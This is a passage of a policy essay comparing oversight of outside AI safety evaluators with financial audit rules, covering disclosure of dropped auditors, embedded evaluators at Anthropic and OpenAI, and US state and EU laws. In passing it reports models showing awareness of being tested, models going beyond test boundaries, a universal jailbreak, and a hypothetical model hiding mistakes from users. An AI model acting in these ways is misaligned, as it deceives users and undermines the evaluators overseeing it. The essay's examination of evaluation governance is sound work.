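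A second reader from another organisation is much cheaper. This person does the job of an audit's reviewing partner, but has no reason to protect the evaluator's relationship with the developer. A few days might be enough to read the unredacted draft, look at the evidence for the main conclusions and ask what the team accepted without checking. The reader should be free to publish a short note of disagreement. The government institutes could supply some of these readers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including Japan, Canada and Kenya, and not all of them have a leading domestic developer they might want to favour.

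However, a second reader sees mainly what the first team collected and might not notice that the developer withheld something. The reader also needs the developer's consent to see confidential material, so a second reader should be written into the contract before the work starts.

Naming the lead author of an evaluation takes almost no effort and lets outsiders see how long the same person has judged the same company, though it doesn't limit anyone's tenure. Investors in American companies couldn't routinely look up the lead audit partner's name until 2017, so the researchers who found those 171 changes of partner had to search 1.3 million company filings. METR named the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident. If every report also listed the lead's earlier engagements with the developer, readers could easily count them.

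An evaluator could name a lead for each developer now and replace that lead after about three years, with the successor shadowing the final engagement. Nobody has evidence for exactly three years, but the five-year limit for auditors seems long for people who may publish several reports a year on the same company. Evaluators too small to rotate leads could use second readers instead. Rules requiring a developer to change its evaluating organisation should wait until more than three organisations are qualified to evaluate each kind of danger.

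## What happens when a developer drops an evaluator

An AI developer can stop working with an evaluator without telling anyone, whereas audit law makes a company disclose the circumstances when its auditor leaves. Auditors sometimes leave before rotation rules require it, usually for ordinary reasons such as a lower bid from another firm, but occasionally because they were about to give an opinion that managers didn't want. The law requires disclosure because investors can't tell from the departure alone why the auditor left.

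### How audit law makes dismissal costly

At a listed American company, the audit committee hires the auditor, decides whether to keep it and settles its disputes with management over financial reporting. A finance chief who wants to drop a difficult auditor therefore has to persuade independent directors, who will probably ask the auditor for its account.

A company must report its auditor's departure within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies tell investors about important events. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, sets out what the notice must contain. The company has to state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor chose to leave, whether the audit committee approved the change, and whether either of the auditor's last two annual opinions was anything other than clean. It must also describe any disagreement from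 the last two fiscal years and the months since that the auditor would have mentioned in its opinion if the company had not resolved it to the auditor's satisfaction. Settled disagreements count too, so managers can't avoid disclosure by giving way at the last minute.

Item 304 also requires the company to disclose certain warnings from the auditor, even if the two didn't disagree about them. One example is a warning that the auditor can no longer rely on what managers say.

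The company then has to show the auditor the notice and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it. The company files that letter publicly, normally within ten business days of the notice. A company that invents a harmless explanation therefore risks having the auditor publicly contradict it.

But the rule doesn't require a company to give its reason for the change, and many notices contain little more than a statement that there were no disagreements.

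Under EU law, a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include a difference of opinion over accounting treatments or audit procedures. If an auditor leaves before its term ends, it and the company must both explain why to the national audit regulator, but the company may never have to describe a disagreement in public. An American company can dismiss an auditor over a disagreement but has to tell investors about it.

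### Shopping for a better opinion

Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor who will accept what another would not. Item 304 addresses this by requiring a company to disclose whether, in the two years before it hired a new auditor, it consulted that firm about how to account for a particular transaction or what opinion the firm might give.

Researchers at first found little sign that opinion-shopping worked, because companies often changed auditors after a bad opinion but usually got no better opinion from the new one. Clive Lennox argued in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that comparing opinions before and after a switch was the wrong test. Troubled companies switch more often and tend to stay in trouble, so the old auditor might have been even more likely than the new one to give a bad opinion. Using data on UK companies, Lennox estimated how likely each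 company was to get an unfavourable opinion if it switched auditors and if it didn't. He found that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice.

The result depends on Lennox's statistical model, because nobody can observe the opinion a dismissed auditor would have given. It also implies that some companies shopped for favorable opinions by keeping a lenient auditor, which would not show up in change-of-auditor notices.

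An AI developer can shop for evaluators more easily than a company can shop for auditors. It doesn't need an evaluator's approval to release a model, and it can divide the work so that each evaluator sees only part of it. It can also offer each one different terms, as OpenAI did with four evaluators in November 2026. Mother Jones criticised the company for this in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Different questions require different access, but an evaluator that holds out for more access knows that others have accepted less. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement for this reason.

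### What evaluators have instead

No American law requires a frontier developer to keep an evaluator, give notice before ending its access, or explain the decision. European rules call for developers to give outside evaluators access, but do not entitle any particular evaluator to it. An evaluator's access to the next model therefore depends mainly on whether the developer wants to keep working with it.

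The prospect of being dropped can influence an evaluator even if the developer makes no threat. METR and Redwood Research worried that a harsh report on the Hugging Face incident might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They said this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access has a downside.

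A company could withdraw from METR's Frontier Risk Report without the public being told. This is close to the opposite of an Item 4.01 notice, the SEC filing in which a public company discloses that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed.

| Question | Item 4.01 and Item 304 | Silent exit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the public learn that the relationship ended? | Yes, within four business days | No |
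| Who ended it? | The company says whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left | The company may leave at will, but the public doesn't learn that it did |
| Who approved the decision? | The company says whether the audit committee or board did | Unknown |
| Were there earlier bad findings? | The company describes any opinion in the last two years that was not clean | The private report stays private |
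| Did the two sides disagree? | The company describes serious disagreements, including settled ones | Unknown |
| Does the examiner give its side? | Yes, in a letter that the company files | No |
| Who comes next? | The company names the new auditor and discloses certain earlier consultations | Unknown, and the next evaluator may not know that there was an earlier one |

METR offered the silent exit to get companies to join a pilot with no precedent, and without it there might not have been a report. The silent exit will conceal less in a second round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, because readers will notice if Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI is missing from the new report. They still won't know why, and they won't know about a company that joins for the first time and then leaves.

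### Cases on the public record

Few public cases exist of an evaluator losing access, getting less access than before, or disappearing from a developer's documents. None of the cases below shows that a developer punished an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

The clearest example of shortened access comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to assess some of its latest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The change affected testers in general, so it looks like a result of haste rather than a response to any one tester.

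A year later, experts at the UK's AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI wasn't able to verify the final safeguards itself. The public therefore had to take OpenAI's word for the fix, though this isn't evidence that OpenAI meant to keep AISI out.

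Apollo Research is the best example of an evaluator missing from later system cards. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists its contributions to system cards up to July 2026, with 12 entries for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The last Anthropic entry, dated 5 February 2026, states that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model had so often shown signs of knowing it was being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without further experiments, which would have taken considerable time.

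In this case Apollo declined, and Anthropic published the reason, which Item 304 wouldn't have required. Apollo's later absence is harder to interpret, because Anthropic kept releasing models and Apollo's list doesn't show whether Anthropic stopped asking, Apollo kept declining, or the two had moved on to other work. An Item 304 notice would have shown whether either of the first two happened.

A missing name can also wrongly suggest that a developer has dropped an evaluator. In July 2025, OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Pattern Labs later changed its name to Irregular, so the old name disappeared. OpenAI also told the institute that it reported outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so an evaluator could test a model and still not appear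 in the system card.

OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, in autumn 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing some with an outside AI safety organisation. The three replied that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

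Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the dismissed OpenAI employees had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and outsiders can't tell which is right. OpenAI didn't drop METR and signed a new agreement with it soon afterwards, but employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs may well say less to the next evaluator.

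Developers can have good reasons to end or suspend access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. METR reported the same month that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer that suspended an evaluator after such an incident might be acting responsibly or using the incident as an excuse. To judge which, readers would need to know whether the developer and the evaluator had also been arguing about a finding.

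### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

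At the end of the month, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The accord is one page long and doesn't say how the reviews should work.

Despite their public promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved in the evaluators' favour.

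One week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It had set up three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. METR is in the top tier, which has the most access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

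OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements. The table sets out what the companies and evaluators had made public.

| Evaluator | Task | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date given | No veto; METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | One review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
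| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and checks on behaviour | Not given | Details unsettled in October |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Not given | Not given |
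| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Not given | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what the two chief executives promised. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details if there is a strong enough reason. METR's team there is also separate from the rest of METR, whose other researchers can't see its work even if they collaborate with Anthropic themselves. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives both details.

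OpenAI's terms are much narrower. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to others, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected the relationships to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

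OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He thinks the projects are worth having but fall short of Altman's promise, which seems right.

Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. A company has to vet outsiders before giving them access to its secrets, but the same power would let OpenAI keep out a particular researcher who had annoyed it, as Enron did when it complained about Carl Bass. The public would probably never hear about it. The contract could limit refusals to security grounds and require OpenAI to give its reasons in writing.

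Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while judging one of the most sensitive parts of the risk report, even if Anthropic only intends to check that SecureBio handles secrets well. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing in advance the criteria it will use to decide.

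Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work. Faculty belongs to Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. An auditor with such a partnership would normally have to give up either the partnership or the audit. If Faculty's report were unfavorable to Anthropic, Accenture could lose business worth far more than an evaluation contract.

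Accounts of the seven arrangements don't specify who may end one early or whether anyone would have to announce it. Safeguards on early termination should be graded as absent until someone publishes terms that provide them. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

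OpenAI may not need to dismiss an evaluator, because at least two of its engagements will end soon. A company that decides not to reappoint its auditor still has to file a notice under Item 4.01. But if OpenAI doesn't invite Apollo back after four months, both can truthfully say the project is complete.

One person told Reuters that the companies were also discussing a rule to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could leave the evaluator with only one developer to work with and make a dismissal much more damaging. METR's separate teams are a better solution if METR has enough staff to keep them apart.

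At the start of December, it was too early to know what Anthropic or OpenAI would do with a report it disliked. Anthropic had one team in place, SecureBio's review under way and other partnerships at an early stage. METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the announcement, but it had begun some of that work before its team moved in. OpenAI had signed contracts, with reports still to come, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if Apollo and Transluce had started on 16 November, Transluce would not have finished until the end of December and Apollo until mid-March.

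### Testing without permission

An evaluator that loses its privileged access can still test a released model as a customer. Developers' terms allow most ordinary measurement, such as timing a model on programming tasks or checking how often its answers are wrong, but they are stricter about tests of safeguards. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from bypassing its protective measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking for harmful outputs without its authorisation. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent has to attempt what these terms prohibit.

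In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking AI developers for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. They complained that developers applied their rules too broadly and that researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

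A developer that promises to protect researchers must agree not to sue them and not to close their accounts. The promise about accounts matters more in practice, because a developer can close an account in minutes without going to court. It is also harder to make, because a criminal looking for a jailbreak behaves much like a researcher until the researcher reports it. The developer could ask researchers to register first, but unless someone else handled the registrations, the developer would be choosing who may examine it.

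OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that protect people who report ordinary security flaws, such as a way to read other users' data. Jailbreaks generally fall under separate bounty programmes, some open only to selected applicants. A researcher outside those programmes who shows that a model lies or helps with weapons has much less protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main hacking law. But that policy covers security flaws, which doesn't obviously include dishonesty in a model, and it doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

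Anthropic has shown that a developer can separate safety testing from other uses. At the end of July 2025, it stopped OpenAI from using Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had allegedly broken its terms, but said it would still allow access for evaluation and safety work. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* reported Anthropic's position and OpenAI's reply that its use was standard industry practice. OpenAI was a rival and not an independent evaluator, so the case is a precedent only for the idea. Anthropic could make the same exception for any qualified evaluator, including one it had just dropped.

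In another public letter, in September 2026, evaluators set out minimum conditions for their work, including protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours for auditors who follow established good practice, while ensuring that people who are harmed can still hold someone liable. Until such protections exist, an evaluator planning to test safeguards as a customer should ask for written permission and mention any refusal in its report.

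### A change-of-evaluator notice

Suppose that a developer called Larkfield AI has dropped an evaluator called Tern. Both are hypothetical, as is Tern's successor, Brack. If Item 304 applied to AI evaluations, Larkfield would have to publish something like this:

> **Change of external evaluator, 9 March 2027.** On 4 March, Larkfield ended its agreement with Tern three months early. Our head of safety proposed the decision, and the board's safety committee approved it. Tern issued two reports on our models in the past two years. The first had no reservations. In the second, Tern declined to reach a conclusion on deception because we had not given it the model's full reasoning. We had two disagreements with Tern in that time. In November, it asked for records of how our staff use the model. We supplied them in December, and Tern was satisfied. In January, we drafted a system card stating that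 our new model hides mistakes from users in fewer than 1 per cent of long tasks. Tern measured 12 per cent. We believe Tern's tasks were unusually hard, and we did not resolve this disagreement. On 20 February, Tern told us it could no longer rely on our written answers about training because two of them had proved wrong. We have corrected both. We have engaged Brack to test the new model. Before doing so, we asked Brack whether it would count a mistake as hidden if the model admitted it when asked, and Brack said it would not. Tern may answer any question Brack asks, including about unreleased models. We gave Tern this notice on 8 March and asked for a letter stating whether it agrees. We will publish the letter unedited within ten business days.

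Tern might reply, "We agree with paragraphs 1 and 3 to 8. We cannot confirm paragraph 2, because the committee never spoke to us. Larkfield did not object when we used the same tasks for our first report."

Larkfield hasn't given a reason for ending the agreement, and Item 304 wouldn't require one. But readers now know about the 12 per cent and, from paragraph 6, why Brack may report a lower figure for the same model. Without the notice, they would see only a system card with Brack's name and a reassuring number. None of the eight paragraphs reveals how Larkfield trains its models or how to attack them.

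The hardest part of adapting the rule is deciding when it applies. Evaluators do many one-off jobs, and readers would learn little from a notice at the end of each. A developer could publish one when it ends an engagement early, refuses an extension the evaluator requested, or releases a new model without having it tested by the evaluator that tested the previous model for the same danger. The third case would have covered Apollo's absence from Anthropic's later system cards, and the notice might have been a single harmless sentence.

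Item 304's test for a disagreement needs less change because, even without an agreed standard for a safe model, an evaluator can say what it would have put in its report. However, the contract would have to exempt Tern's letter from the confidentiality clause, or Larkfield could stop Tern from mentioning the 12 per cent.

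## What makes the safeguards enforceable

No law requires a developer to publish a notice like Larkfield's. A listed company files one because the SEC can sue it if it doesn't. The other independence rules for auditors also rely on someone outside the engagement who can discover a breach and punish it. Several American states and the EU have begun to write rules for AI evaluators, but most of these rules don't make anyone responsible for discovering and punishing breaches.

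### How regulators enforce the audit rules

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed American company, and registered firms must hand over their working papers on request. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, then read the records and question the audit team.

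The most serious fault inspectors look for is an opinion that the firm signed without enough evidence. They found this in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The accounts in those cases weren't necessarily wrong, since an auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence. The inspectors also choose some audits because they are difficult, so these rates may overstate how common the fault is. But 20 per cent is still a poor result for the best-staffed firms after two decades of inspections.

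The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing listed companies, or cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm because hundreds of staff had shared answers to training tests and the firm had given investigators false information. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, so they can't withhold money after an unwelcome inspection.

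Auditors must also report some of their clients' wrongdoing. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must inform management and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. The auditor must report to the full board if the act is material to the accounts, managers don't deal with it, and the auditor expects to resign or give something other than a clean opinion as a result. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If the auditor gets no proof that the board did so, it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns. Private parties can't sue the auditor over what that report says.

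Unlike a financial auditor, an AI evaluator that discovers a crime at a developer has no duty to report it, and its confidentiality agreement may leave it unsure whether it can tell a regulator.

Investors can enforce the rules too. If a company sells shares using audited accounts that turn out to be materially wrong, investors can sue the auditor, which must then prove that it investigated properly. Investors who bought their shares later on the stock market have a harder case, because they must prove that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly. In 1999, for example, Ernst & Young agreed to pay $335 million to shareholders of Cendant, whose accounts it had audited. Anthropic's auditor would face this risk in a share sale, but METR probably wouldn't unless it agreed to be named in the offering documents as an expert whose report the documents used.

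The PCAOB's future has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan because it broke the rules on what such a bill may contain. That summer the SEC's chairman asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the PCAOB about a tenth smaller than the previous year's, and in early 2026 it appointed a mostly new board under Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner. The PCAOB still inspects audit firms.

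### How oversight failed at Wirecard

Germany also had auditors with legal duties, an audit regulator and a financial supervisor, but none of them stopped the fraud at Wirecard. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the company's 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in Philippine bank accounts and had probably never existed. One of the most basic checks in auditing is to ask a bank directly about the cash it holds. The Financial Times reported that in earlier years EY had not done this with a bank in Singapore that supposedly held Wirecard's cash, and had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

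The German authorities also handled Wirecard badly. When the Financial Times reported suspicious accounting at the company in early 2019, the financial supervisor, BaFin, temporarily banned investors from betting against its shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. A private panel that reviewed company accounts for the state left most of its inquiry to one employee. Ralf Bose, the head of the audit regulator, APAS, traded Wirecard shares in spring 2020 while APAS was looking into EY's audits, and he later lost his job.

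The penalties were also small compared with the billions that investors had lost. In 2023, APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years, but let it keep its existing ones. German law had capped an auditor's liability to a listed client for ordinary negligence at €4 million, and parliament raised the cap to €16 million after the scandal.

A supervisor therefore needs enough staff, rules against conflicts of interest in its own office, and penalties large enough to matter to the firm.

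### Illinois makes an audit compulsory

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the only American AI law that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

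From 2028, the act requires an annual audit of any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model.

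The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Read literally, the act therefore requires the auditor to compare the developer's public claims with its private evidence. METR did this when it objected to Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make any payment depend on the results. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that term, so it isn't yet clear whether it covers free computing credits, or a large donor to the auditor who owns part of the developer. The ban applies to the auditing organisation and doesn't mention its employees. The report has to disclose employees' conflicts of interest, so an employee could apparently own shares in the developer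 if the report disclosed it.

An Illinois auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer may restrict how the auditor takes notes and may stop it from copying or keeping documents. Unlike a financial auditor, which must keep usable records, an Illinois auditor working under the strictest permitted terms might have little evidence to support its conclusions if someone later questioned them.

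The auditor writes and signs the report, which must describe its methods and list everyone who worked on it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, whereas a listed company can't edit its auditor's opinion. The developer must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, but the act doesn't give the auditor a right to object publicly to the redactions or the summary. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, so even the attorney general may see only what the developer has left in.

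Only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking the act's other main rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's emergency management agency can also impose penalties, but only over unpaid fees and the disclosure statement that each large developer must file every year. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of that revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. Publishing an unfavourable audit could hurt them more than the fine, if enough of it is left unredacted.

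All these penalties fall on the developer. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although none exist for frontier AI, and to have access to people with expertise in frontier AI safety. It doesn't create a register of auditors or provide for inspections. It also doesn't limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor or require the developer to explain a change of auditor.

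Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. This could help a developer find and fix problems. It would also let a developer try several auditors and hire the most lenient, and the act would not require it to disclose the trials. Financial audit rules do require a company to disclose certain consultations it had with an auditor before hiring that firm.

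A developer could eventually follow a federal law instead of the Illinois law, if Illinois decides that the two are equivalent. The federal law would have to require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

In September 2026, California adopted two laws that approach the problem from the other side. Neither makes a developer undergo an audit.

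The first, SB 813, concerns auditors that want a state designation. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether each organization is free of developers' control and doesn't depend on them for its operations or management. Designated organizations report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their assessments.

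Developers have little reason to volunteer for assessment under California's law, although Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind the bill, said it showed that the state was "taking the lead" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). An earlier draft would have presumed in court that certified developers had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but doesn't settle it. This is probably an improvement, because a developer that could gain legal protection from a favourable assessment would have had an even stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor.

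The second law, AB 1405, has more detailed independence rules. A public register of AI auditors must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives these rules for registered auditors:

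- They can't audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count as such a tie.
- They can't audit anything they materially designed, developed or operated for the company.
- Individuals can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.
- Someone who held a responsible job in the area under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before working on the audit.

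An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job once the audit is over, so the hope of being hired can still influence the audit.

Under these rules, Apollo couldn't carry out a covered audit of an anti-scheming method it had developed for OpenAI, and Faculty would have trouble auditing Anthropic because of Accenture's partnership with the company. But the law may not apply to either evaluator, because it covers only audits linked to compliance with California law, which probably excludes ordinary tests of a model. It may well cover a review of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish, so METR might have to register before doing some of its present work.

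AB 1405 also has a requirement similar to the audit rule on scope limitations. The report must describe anything within the agreed scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. However, the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so if managers withheld evidence, they could be the only readers to learn that it was missing.

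California's agency can investigate complaints about an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Auditors must keep their supporting records for at least ten years, three more than the PCAOB requires, and they can't punish employees who report them to the authorities. But the law doesn't provide for routine inspections, and a developer pleased with a lenient audit won't complain. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

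### New York supervises the developers

New York finalized its own law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original version would have required a third party to review each developer's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act has no audit requirement. Large developers must instead state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer could apparently comply by saying none were involved.

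New York is putting more effort into supervising developers directly. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The attorney general also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

New York has also launched a public research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the new office review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the project has $55 million in donations and capital. Developers won't choose who reviews their frameworks, which is an advantage over Illinois. But the centre will need good access to unreleased models to do more than read documents, and it should disclose whether any of its donors have a stake in a developer.

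### The EU's code and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and manage their risks, but it doesn't require the tester to be an outsider. Developers can show how they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories will have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless either the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone suitable.

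Appendix 3.4 of the Code calls for testers to have suitable expertise, access to the model, computing power and enough time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. In 2025, OpenAI gave testers only days, which would have been hard to reconcile with that suggestion. The Code describes independence in general terms and sets no limit on fee dependence or length of service.

The developer chooses the evaluator and gives the Commission's AI Office any outside evaluation reports it can share. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain why. The public may see only a summary of the developer's own report.

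Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Code's requirement for outside evaluation is therefore firmer than an ordinary company policy but not quite a legal rule. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, 200 times the largest single penalty in Illinois.

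The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or when the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. The developer can't choose or dismiss the experts. This is the strongest safeguard in any of these instruments against a developer picking its own examiner, although the Commission will probably use it rarely.

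In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord also mentions internal controls and a board committee, so a company could use it as the basis for something like an audit committee. But it doesn't say who would choose or pay the auditor, what independence means or what the public would see, and no court could enforce it. It therefore counts as a published policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to embed evaluators do too, until a contract backs them.

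### What has become law

The table compares the AI instruments, as they stood at the start of December 2026, with an American financial audit.

| Instrument | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Who chooses and pays? | What does independence mean? | What must the public see? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audit | Yes, every year | Audit committee chooses; company pays | Detailed rules on fees, shares, other services and jobs | Full signed opinion | PCAOB and SEC |
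| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | Summary and report, both redacted or written by the developer | Nobody |
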